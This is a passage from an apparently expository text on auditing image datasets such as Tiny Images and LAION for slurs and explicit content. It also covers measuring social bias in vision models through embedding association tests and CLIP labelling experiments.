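Prabhu and Birhane also examined the labels of a second, previously unaudited dataset built on WordNet. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes this collection of 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, each 32 × 32 pixels, loosely labelled with 75,062 nouns. The nouns included racist and sexist slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the same racial slur, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

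The makers withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020, apologised, and asked people to delete their copies. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) quotes their explanation. They had collected the pictures automatically, and there were so many, all so small, that even checking them by hand couldn't guarantee finding every offensive one. Deleting the categories named after slurs, as ImageNet's team planned to do, would have left any offensive pictures under ordinary labels.

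### LAION-400M and its captions

By 2021 developers were moving to datasets with captions in place of categories, which left auditors with no list to read. LAION, a nonprofit organisation, created LAION-400M as an open counterpart to the private dataset behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that produces embeddings for both pictures and text. The raw material came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many pages attach a description called alt text to a picture, mainly so that software can read it aloud to blind people. A program collected pictures with their alt text, and CLIP then measured how well each pair matched, using the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *u* and *v*:

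similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION dropped every image-text pair that scored below 0.3 and kept 413,871,335.

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) first used LAION's search page. Ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" returned pornography, and their search results included scenes of rape. Because the search page relied on CLIP, the search method could have contributed to these results, so they also searched the captions directly. A sexual or violent term appeared in the caption or web address of 28.2% of the 37,769 entries whose captions contained "Latina", and 34.1% of the 34,516 whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin.

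These percentages are rough. The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", so an advertisement for an adult's costume would count, and so would "photo" if the program matched parts of words. LAION's automatic flag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues take this as evidence that the flag was unreliable, but some of the disagreement may come from their word list. The pictures they looked at establish that the dataset contained violent pornography, though the amount is much less certain.

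### Hateful captions at two dataset sizes

Some makers of large datasets had argued that sheer size could make up for poor captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a larger dataset was at least no worse. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later collection of about two billion pictures with English captions. Each dataset consists of many files, and they drew 100,000 captions from every file, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A language classifier scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any of the scores exceeded 0.5:

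hate content rate = 100 × (captions that failed ÷ captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper gives a deliberately cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the upper end of the first estimate's margin of error (0.304%) with the lower end of the second's (0.341%).

The samples are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation of the increase. Dataset size may not have caused it either, because LAION had also lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in pairs that matched less well. The rates are also low enough for the classifier's mistakes to matter. If it wrongly flagged 3 in every 1,000 harmless captions, those mistakes alone would account for the whole rate in the smaller dataset. It gave a hate score of 0.902 to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending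 would go to "illegal immigrants", which some readers would call hateful and others merely political.

The study gives firmer evidence that an audit of one version of a dataset is a poor guide to the next. Someone who had audited only LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million failing captions in LAION-2B-en, while the sample from LAION-2B-en suggested between 7.9 and 8.6 million.

### Illegal images and later audits

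In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. They relied heavily on matching hashes against lists of known images, since possessing such images is a crime in many countries even for researchers. LAION took its datasets offline and in August 2024 released a version without the links that child-protection organisations had helped to identify. Because matching finds only images that are already on a list, the new version may still link to others.

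More recent audits again examine who appears in the images, now with enough computing power to go beyond samples. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covers the entire dataset, using automatic tools to draw boxes around 276 million people and label their apparent gender and race. Crime-related content appeared disproportionately with men and with people the software labelled as Black or Middle Eastern.

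The study also compared the dataset with the behaviour of CLIP and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. How often women and men appeared alongside a concept in the dataset predicted 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. This is a correlation based on automatic labels, but it is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the data. The rest could come from the training process or from patterns the labels didn't capture.

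*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines age, gender, race and emotion in the LAION-5B dataset, and links between them, such as between gender and emotion. It reports several demographic and emotional biases. The emotion labels need particular caution because people often smile for a camera whatever they feel. Crawford and Paglen made a similar objection in 2019 to a dataset of posed facial expressions.

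### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering doesn't fully solve the problems in image datasets, because filters have biases too. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave the portrait a similarity score of 0.28 with a caption calling her an astronaut and 0.31 with one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Only the housewife caption would have passed LAION's cutoff of 0.3. The researchers wrote both captions themselves, so the example shows that the filter can score a stereotyped caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often it did. CLIP's model card included a warning that untested use of the model could be harmful, but LAION still used CLIP to build its dataset.

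A filter that checks only pictures can also miss harmful captions. LAION provided a score for explicit content, which its program calculated from the picture alone. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues removed the pictures that scored above the recommended limit, but about 0.24% of the remaining captions still scored as probably hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures they accompanied were inoffensive. Checking both the caption and the picture would catch more of these cases.

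Stricter filters cause problems too. A program that deletes every image with "lesbian" in its caption, because pornographic sites use the word so often, would also delete two women's wedding photographs. OpenAI lowered the share of women in DALL·E 2's training data when it filtered out sexual images. Birhane and colleagues would prefer that dataset makers publish the raw scores from several filters, so that someone building a tool for children's books could set a stricter limit than someone generating stock photographs.

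Cleaning a dataset helps only if people use the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on the full ImageNet or a variant of it. Twenty of the models dated from after the 2021 clean-up, but only one of the 65 used the cleaned version. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website, and most of the rest used companies' own copies. The survey covers only one library and models up to 2023, so it can't show what developers use now.

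Withdrawing a dataset has similar limits. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier study of three withdrawn datasets, including Tiny Images. The study found that the datasets were still available through file-sharing sites and that researchers had used them in hundreds of papers after the withdrawals. Two popular smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, consist of pictures taken from Tiny Images. Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it.

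### The case for open datasets

Every audit in this section was possible because outsiders had access to the data. Google hadn't released JFT-300M, so Prabhu and Birhane could say almost nothing about it except that it had more than 300 million pictures in about 18,000 categories. Birhane and colleagues thought that companies' private datasets, if filtered automatically, almost certainly had the same faults as LAION-400M. That is a reasonable guess, since the pictures probably come from similar places, but nobody outside the companies can test it.

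LAION published its data and received years of criticism, while companies that kept theirs secret avoided most of it. This gives companies an incentive to keep their data secret. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues praised LAION for opening the dataset even as they condemned its contents, and they argued against withdrawing it. Crawford and Paglen also worried about withdrawals, because researchers need access to the data to trace a model's bias back to its source.

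The people pictured have good reasons to object to open access to these datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found that they could easily identify women in ImageNet's voyeuristic photographs with a face search engine, and a blackmailer could do the same. Like the people in IBM's Flickr photographs, these women had never agreed to be in a dataset. No argument for research access could justify sharing images of child abuse.

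In 2021, Birhane and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, making datasets like LAION-400M available for research under a licence that bans commercial use. Researchers could still audit the datasets, but a licence can't recall copies that people already have. For private datasets, Birhane and colleagues wanted companies to give access to independent auditors, who would publish their findings. Auditors would also need money and computers, since just storing LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes. Prabhu and Birhane suggested publishing an "audit card" with each dataset, listing its purpose, known faults and measurements such as the number of people pictured. A company could fill one in without releasing any pictures, but outsiders couldn't check it, just as they can't check a private dataset's datasheet.

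## Tests of associations inside image models, 2020–2025

Outsiders can download some models, such as CLIP, that were trained on private datasets, and compare the embeddings each model produces for pictures they choose. In October 2020, Steed and Caliskan published the Image Embedding Association Test, which uses such comparisons to find stereotypes. The test requires no labels or access to the training data, and a developer can run it before building anything on the model.

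### From reaction times to embeddings

The method is adapted from a test for people, the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. It measures how quickly someone can sort words or pictures. A participant might press one key for anything that is a flower or pleasant, and another for anything that is an insect or unpleasant. Then the pairings are switched, so insects share a key with pleasant things. Most people slow down, and psychologists take the delay as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. If men and women replace flowers and insects, and careers and family replace pleasant and unpleasant things, the same procedure tests for a gender stereotype.

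A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so in 2017 Caliskan and two other researchers measured the similarity between word embeddings instead. If a language model's embedding for "woman" was closer to "arts" than to "science", and the reverse was true for "man", they counted this as the machine equivalent of people's association of women with the arts and men with science.

Pictures are harder to test than words because no single pixel means "office". Steed and Caliskan therefore represented each concept with a set of pictures and compared the embeddings of whole pictures. For "male", they searched for pictures of people such as a father, a boy and an uncle. This makes the choice of pictures part of the test. A search for "pleasantness" mostly returned cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so they used pictures of things that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant in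 an earlier experiment, such as a sunset and a morgue.

### The calculation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model associates men with careers and women with family. The test needs pictures of men (*X*), women (*Y*), careers (*A*) and families (*B*). Each picture of a person, *w*, gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the career pictures minus its average similarity to the family pictures:

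s(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the same measure that LAION used to match pictures with captions. A picture with an average similarity of 0.60 to careers and 0.30 to families scores 0.30. The test statistic adds up the men's scores and subtracts the women's:

S(*X*, *Y*) = Σ s(*x*) − Σ s(*y*)

To find out how easily chance could produce such a difference, the tester mixes the pictures of men and women together, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger result than the real one:

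p = Pr[S(*X*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ) > S(*X*, *Y*)]

Finally, the effect size, *d*, describes how clearly the two groups' scores separate:

d = (mean of s(*x*) − mean of s(*y*)) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the pictures in *X* and *Y*

If two pictures of men score 0.30 and 0.20 and two pictures of women score 0.10 and 0.00, the group means are 0.25 and 0.05, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of all four scores gives *d*. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three, is 0.129, so *d* is about 1.55. The population version divides by four and is 0.112, so *d* is about 1.79. Steed and Caliskan's formula doesn't specify which version to use, but with 80 pictures the choice changes *d* by less than 1%.

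An effect size of 1.55 sounds impressive, since by convention anything above 0.8 is large. But there are only six ways to divide four pictures into two pairs:

| Scores placed in the "men" group | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 (the real grouping) | 0.40 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 and 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 and 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 and 0.00 | −0.40 |

The real grouping gives the largest possible result, but a random split would match it one time in six. The p-value should therefore be 1/6, or about 0.17, and no other scores for four pictures could make it smaller. The published formula would give a p-value of zero, because it counts only splits whose result is strictly larger than the real one. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, avoid this problem by also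 counting splits with an equal result. The difference stops mattering as the sets grow. Four pictures per group allow 70 splits and six allow 924. Forty allow more than 10²³, which is too many to list, so Sirotkin and colleagues drew up to 10,000 at random.

The effect size *d* can't exceed 2 when the two groups are equally large, because a wider gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation. It also doesn't measure how far apart the embeddings are. If all four scores in the example were a hundred times smaller, *d* would be the same. A large *d* therefore means that the model separates the two groups consistently, though the difference in similarity may be too small to affect a product.

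### The first results

Steed and Caliskan tested two models from the summer of 2020, both long since superseded. OpenAI's iGPT learned by predicting each pixel of a picture from the pixels before it. Google's SimCLRv2 learned by matching altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and one with distorted colours. Both had trained on the 2012 version of ImageNet without its labels, so the offensive names of some ImageNet categories could not have caused the test's results.

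Researchers recreated 15 tests that psychologists had used on people and ran them on image models. In eight of the tests, at least one of the models gave a significant result in the same direction as people. The table shows seven of the 15. A positive *d* means the model's association matches the one usually found in people.

| Comparison | Pictures per group | iGPT *d* (p) | SimCLRv2 *d* (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
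| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men and women; career and family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men and women; science and liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| Light and dark skin; pleasant and unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| White and Black people; tools and weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Thin and fat people; pleasant and unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
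| European and African Americans; pleasant and unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

The flower test checks the method, because nearly everyone prefers flowers and the preference harms nobody. Both models passed it, though iGPT did so only narrowly. The gender–career result is the most convincing of the social results because it appeared in both models, the image sets were fairly large, and the family pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so the models couldn't simply be matching women with pictures that contained more women.

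The race test gave no evidence of the expected bias. In both models, the six pictures of African Americans were slightly closer to the pleasant pictures than the six of European Americans were. Steed and Caliskan also ran a new version on iGPT with 40 pictures of White people and 40 of Black people, half of each group women. With these pictures, the model associated White people with pleasantness instead (*d* = 1.16, *p* < 0.001). The larger set deserves more weight, but anyone who had run only the first version might have wrongly reassured people.

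A bias could also disappear when the test used new pictures. iGPT's association between men and science had a *d* of 0.44 with the original pictures and 0.00 with a set with equal numbers of White and Black people. When the researchers compared White men with Black men, iGPT associated the Black men more with careers (*d* = 0.89). They suggest that ImageNet may contain few pictures of Black men in other settings.

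### Lenient thresholds and small sets

Steed and Caliskan counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. If none of the 15 biases existed and the two models' results were independent, about three tests would still be significant in at least one model by chance, but eight were. All eight are also significant in at least one model at 0.05, where chance would account for one or two, so the overall result doesn't depend on the lenient threshold. However, iGPT's results for flowers and for weapons are significant only at 0.1.

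The number of pictures matters more. Ten of the 15 tests used fewer than ten pictures per group, and only three of those ten found a significant association. All five tests with ten or more pictures per group found one. This fits the researchers' explanation that small sets hid some biases. The disability test, for example, compared only four pictures of disabled people with four of other people, so its lack of a significant result is almost no evidence about whether the model is biased.

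A small set of pictures can also suggest a bias that isn't there. If the six pictures of Black people happen to be darker or more tightly cropped than the six of White people, the test may pick up that difference rather than one related to race. Adding pictures helps only if they represent the group well, and Steed and Caliskan worried that image search results from further down the page would be less typical of the group.

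To measure how often the test gives false alarms, they randomly shuffled the pictures from the flower test 1,000 times. The test found bias in 10.3% of these meaningless groupings at a threshold of 0.1 and in 1.2% at 0.01, close to the 10% and 1% expected from a sound test. But shuffling also breaks up any accidental difference between the sets, such as brighter photographs of flowers. The check therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not show that a significant result comes from the concept the pictures are meant to represent.

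### Completing cropped portraits

iGPT could also generate pictures, so the researchers looked for stereotypes in its output. They took ten portraits generated by another image model, five of people who looked male and five of people who looked female. They cropped each portrait below the neck and had iGPT fill in the rest eight times, which gave 40 completions for each gender.

For the female faces, 52.5% of iGPT's completions (21 of 40) showed a bikini or low-cut top. For the male faces, 7.5% (three) were shirtless or wore a low-cut top, while 42.5% (17) wore a suit or other career-specific clothes. The paper gives no figure for women in career-specific clothes, so readers can compare how often iGPT sexualised women and men, but not how often it showed them in career-specific clothes.

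Steed and Caliskan fairly call this a qualitative case study, because the 40 completions came from only five faces, and three of those faces could have produced all 21 sexualised pictures. The version of iGPT they used worked at 32 × 32 pixels, so someone had to judge necklines from very little detail. Even so, a gap of 21 to three is hard to dismiss, and it was an early warning about a type of system the public would soon use. Much larger studies of generated pictures have since replaced it as evidence.

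The association test can miss stereotypes that appear in the completions, because its result depends on which layer of the model is tested. A model like iGPT processes a picture in many successive layers, and a tester can take embeddings from any of them. Steed and Caliskan used the 20th of 48, because layers near the middle are best for recognising objects. When they tested the final layer, which predicts the next pixel, the gender–career effect fell from 0.62 to 0.04. Only two of the 15 tests were significant at the 0.1 level, about as many as would be expected by chance. Someone who tested only that layer would have found little evidence of bias in iGPT, even though that layer generates the pictures and the pictures were stereotyped.

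### Bias in an untrained network

Sirotkin and colleagues applied the test to 11 models trained on ImageNet without labels. All used the common ResNet-50 architecture, but their training tasks differed. One model had to work out which way up a picture was, for example, and others had to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Contrastive models, such as the SimCLR family, learned to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture.

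At a significance threshold of 0.01, the contrastive models showed between 8 and 12 of the 39 biases tested, while the rotation model showed none. A comparison of five contrastive models with five others gave a p-value of 0.045, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference. More accurate models were not consistently more biased. For example, the model trained to guess the relative positions of parts of a picture was among the least accurate and most biased. A developer might therefore be able to choose a less biased model without losing much accuracy.

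Researchers ran the tests on an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights, expecting to find no biases, and found many. A network that has never seen a picture can't have absorbed a stereotype, so the cause had to be in the test pictures. For 13 of the social biases, the researchers scrambled the pixels of the pictures for the two groups being compared. This destroyed everything recognisable but kept the overall brightness and colours, and 11 of the 13 biases remained.

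Brightness could be a simple explanation for the association between light skin and pleasant things. Pictures of pleasant things, such as sunsets, tend to be brighter than pictures of unpleasant things, such as morgues. Photographs of light-skinned people are also brighter on average than those of dark-skinned people. A network that detects only brightness will therefore place light-skinned people nearer to pleasant things.

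This casts doubt on the skin-tone result for iGPT, one of the largest in the original study, but doesn't refute it, because SimCLRv2 showed no such association on the same pictures. SimCLRv2's training deliberately distorts colours, which may have taught it to ignore brightness, or iGPT may have learned a real stereotype that SimCLRv2 had not. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Testers can guard against this problem by also running every test on an untrained copy of the model and on scrambled pictures. A bias that appears in the original test but in neither control is more likely to be in the trained model.

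### Vision transformers with opposite biases

In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) studied vision transformers, which had by then become the standard type of network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The researchers report that models trained on the same data could have opposite biases, which would mean that a model's stereotypes don't depend only on its training data.

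The paper's main example is a poor one. It contrasts ViT-MAE with ViT-MoCo on a test comparing European Americans with Native Americans, but both models have negative scores in the paper's table, and they were trained on different versions of ImageNet. Other pairs support the claim better. On the race–pleasantness test, BEiT had a *d* of 1.28 and ViT-MSN had −0.78, although both were trained on the larger version of ImageNet. With only six pictures per group, some of that difference could be noise.

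Some associations appeared in all six models compared, which associated women more with family and Arab Muslims less with pleasantness. These associations seem more likely to come from the training data, since they appeared under several training methods.

Brinkmann and colleagues also concluded that models trained to tell pictures apart were less biased than models trained to reconstruct missing parts of them. That conclusion is harder to accept, because all three reconstructing models failed the flower test. ViT-MAE, for instance, had a *d* of −1.15, which means it associated insects with pleasantness. Either the model had learned something very odd or the test was measuring something other than pleasantness. If it was the test, the model's scores for people on the pleasantness tests are equally hard to interpret.

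Repeating the test on the same model can also give a different result. Steed and Caliskan's public code repository, *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*, includes the pictures and precomputed embeddings, so other researchers can easily rerun the test. Steed and Caliskan and Brinkmann and colleagues both tested the large version of iGPT. For the association between Black people and weapons, Steed and Caliskan reported a *d* of 0.86, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues reported 0.13. For age and pleasantness, they reported 0.42 and −0.40, respectively. A different choice of layer or some other detail of the set-up might explain the gap. Readers comparing two models' scores from two papers should expect differences of this size.

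Unlike earlier studies, the transformer study also changed the training data. The researchers used an image generator to repaint people in ImageNet pictures as the other gender, producing 159,393 new pictures, and then trained three models a little longer on these. The gender–career effect fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, barely changed in ViT-MoCo (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly in ViT-MAE (0.59 to 0.64). BEiT also became somewhat less accurate at classifying ordinary objects. Changing the data can therefore reduce a measured bias, but the result depends on how the model learns.

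### Training data and bias in 131 CLIP models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. The models ranged from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers ran 26 tests on each model, some using only pictures, some only text, and some both. All the tests measured associations with pleasantness, so the study covers attitudes towards women and men but not stereotypes about their careers.

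In 78.86% of the 3,406 results, the association ran in the same direction as in people. The tests on flowers and insects and on musical instruments and weapons were among these and gave the largest effects. Results for social groups varied more and sometimes differed between pictures and text. The models associated pleasantness with older people in pictures but with younger people in text.

Ghate and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each factor contributed to the scores while holding the others constant. The training dataset mattered most. Models trained on LAION's data had a *d* that was 0.333 higher on average than models trained on CC12M, a collection whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word for a person. The difference from CC12M was 0.360 for DataComp and 0.608 for "dfn", a family of datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality.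 Model design, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

The result for "dfn" suggests that filtering for accuracy can strengthen stereotypes, as did CLIP's higher score for the "housewife" caption on one portrait. But the estimate combines tests about people with tests about flowers and weapons. A model gets a higher "bias" score if it associates violins more strongly than guns with pleasantness, although nobody would want to correct that. Developers therefore can't use the figure of 0.608 to determine how much more prejudiced a model is against any particular group.

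The finding that data matters most doesn't contradict the earlier studies, in which models with the same data behaved differently, because the studies varied different things. The CLIP models all learned by the same basic method, matching pictures with captions, so comparing them couldn't reveal much about the effect of the method. Sirotkin and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed the method. Together, the results suggest that both data and method affect the associations.

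The study also compared the association scores with accuracy on 35 standard tasks, such as recognising objects. Models that scored higher on the harmless tests were usually more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.82. The pattern was much weaker for social groups. Race bias in pictures rose with accuracy (*r* = 0.35), but most other correlations for race and age were not significant. More accurate models tended to associate women less strongly with pleasantness relative to men (*r* = −0.51 when comparing pictures of people with text). The "downstream performance" in the paper's title means accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a correlation with it doesn't show whether a biased embedding leads a product to treat people worse.

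*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) illustrates better statistical practice for a single model. It compares the embeddings of faces with those of short phrases about occupations and activities, and gives each phrase a score with a margin of error calculated by repeatedly resampling the faces. It also swaps the gender labels to estimate how large the scores would be if gender made no difference. The results show which occupations the model links to men or women and how certain each link is, instead of giving one *d* for "career". However, the method measures only embeddings and does not test what happens when someone uses them.

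### What an association score predicts

Some products use embeddings almost directly. When someone types "friendly person" into a photo library's search box, the software can embed the phrase and return the pictures with the most similar embeddings. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model gets no further training for the task.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model's association scores predict its search results. They used 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and many of the portraits were blends of real ones. They scored each portrait by how much closer its embedding was to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones. Then they had the model pick the 500 words that best matched the portrait, out of about 20,000, and averaged people's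 pleasantness ratings for those words. The scores were predictive if portraits with lower scores also matched words that people rated less pleasant.

Across eight similar experiments on three models, the average rank correlation between the association scores and the search results was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put everything in the same order. This is not very surprising, because the score and the search both depend on the same cosine similarities. A picture whose embedding is close to the most unpleasant words will retrieve unpleasant words. The researchers argue that the link isn't automatic, since its strength varied between groups. When one model searched for pictures to match phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men. Their argument is reasonable, but the study mainly confirms that a search tool inherits the associations of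 the embeddings it uses.

The correlations describe differences between pictures within a group, so they don't measure how much worse one group's results are than another's. The association scores do allow that comparison. They were most negative for Black women, followed by Black men, and most positive for Asian women.

*Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) provides some less circular evidence for zero-shot use. It found that gender gaps in how well vision-language models handled various concepts ran in the same direction as associations in separate word embeddings trained on news text. The associations and the behaviour came from different systems, so shared arithmetic can't explain the match. The more likely explanation is that the two systems' training text contained similar stereotypes.

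Most developers train a model further on their own examples, which can change its associations considerably. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) measured the associations of six models before and after extra training to recognise objects in Open Images, a large public dataset. Positive scores in the table mean that a model associated men with surfboards or cars and women with fashion. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

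| Model | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.03* | 0.58* | 0.96* | 0.76* |
| BiT (trained on the larger ImageNet) | 0.74* | 1.04* | 0.52* | 1.00* |
| MoCo | 0.44* | −0.12 | 0.45* | 0.43* |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37* |

Both stereotypes weakened but persisted in CLIP, and they grew stronger in BiT. MoCo lost its association between men and surfboards but kept the one between men and cars. ResNet-50 started with no significant association and acquired one. A developer who had chosen ResNet-50 for its clean initial score, or rejected MoCo over surfboards, would have relied on a result that changed with the new training data. Ranjit and colleagues found that models tended to keep more of their original associations when the new dataset was small.

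Association tests measure a model's embeddings. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023), Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues studied what models did after further training on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. They measured bias amplification in the original models by hiding the gendered words in captions and having the models guess them. They found that this amplification was unrelated to the amplification after further training. They used a different measure from the association test, so their result doesn't directly refute it, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a bias measured before further training will reappear afterwards at a similar strength.

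Research on text had already found that association tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) increased and reduced the bias in word embeddings and built hundreds of systems on them. Some detected hate speech, and others worked out whom a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a nurse treating a farmer "because she was screaming". If the association test predicted behaviour, systems built on more biased embeddings should have made more unequal errors. Sometimes they did, but in most conditions there was no correlation or a negative one.

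Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that researchers designed the word test as an indicator that embeddings contain human-like associations, and that others later began using it as a predictor. The image test is also more convincing as an indicator. The gender–career association appeared in model after model, which is good evidence that image models learn this stereotype. But no one can calculate from a *d* of 0.62 how many women a recruitment tool built on one of those models will wrongly reject.

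Intervening early may still help, even if early measurements predict little. Cabello and colleagues trained their models for one more round on captions with gendered words replaced, so that "a woman walking her dog" became "a person walking their dog". Most of the models then performed more evenly across pictures of men, women and people of unstated gender when answering questions and retrieving pictures, with little loss of overall accuracy.

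## Tests of the labels models give to photographs of people, since 2021

Researchers can have a model label photographs of people and count how often the labels are insulting or stereotyped. This gets closer to what users see than association tests do. OpenAI's CLIP made labeling tests easy to run because it accepts any labels the user types.

### How CLIP chooses a label

Most earlier classifiers could choose only from the categories in their training data. With CLIP, the user writes candidate phrases, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse". CLIP turns the photograph and each phrase into embeddings, and the phrase most similar to the photograph becomes the label. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), gives the rule for converting the cosine similarities into probabilities that add up to 100%:

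P(phrase *i*) = exp(*t* × similarity *i*) ÷ Σ exp(*t* × similarity *j*)

Here *t* is a scale factor that CLIP learns during training, with a maximum of 100.

Suppose a photograph of a boy has a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a man" and 0.25 to "a photo of a thief". If *t* is 100, the probabilities are 27% and 73%, and CLIP labels the boy a thief. If the user adds "a photo of a child", with a similarity of 0.27, the same model assigns the same photograph a probability of 84% for "child" and 11% for "thief".

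CLIP can't return "none of these" unless the user supplies a phrase to that effect. If a shop supplied only "shopper" and "shoplifter", CLIP would probably label some customers as shoplifters even if all of them were honest. Whoever writes the phrases therefore partly determines which stereotypes can appear, since CLIP can't label anyone a criminal if the list has no criminal labels.

### OpenAI's test with crime and animal labels

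OpenAI published bias tests along with CLIP, and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) discuss them further in *Evaluating CLIP*. The researchers had CLIP label 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race. They used 14 labels that combined FairFace's seven racial categories with its two genders, and added three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

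| FairFace category | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave non-human labels, which repeat an old racist insult, to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* explains that a model like CLIP could learn to link men with crime if many pictures of men come with captions about crime, because training moves the embeddings of those pictures and captions closer together. CLIP's training data is private, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

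The crime results by race are harder to interpret, because White people got these labels most often. Their 24.9% rate may partly reflect poor matches between their photographs and the labels containing "White", rather than an association between White people and crime. In a separate test, CLIP correctly identified the race of 58.3% of White people and 91.3% of everyone else, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is White.

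The researchers noticed that people under 20 were the most likely to receive harmful labels, so they added "child" to the list and ran the test again. The share of people given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% among children aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% among people aged 10 to 19. It fell only from 18.5% to 18.2% among people in their forties, whom the new label didn't fit.

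The rate of harmful labels therefore depends on both the model and the list of labels. A company that tested CLIP with "child" on the list could truthfully report 4.3% for young children, but a customer who left the word out would get a rate eight times as high. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing their list, trying several others and reporting the range of results. They can't try every list a user might write, which is why Agarwal and colleagues want developers to teach users how to choose labels.

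### Labels below the top one

Some software shows every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, so the threshold also affects which labels appear. OpenAI's researchers tested this on photographs of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the threshold to 0.5% added labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

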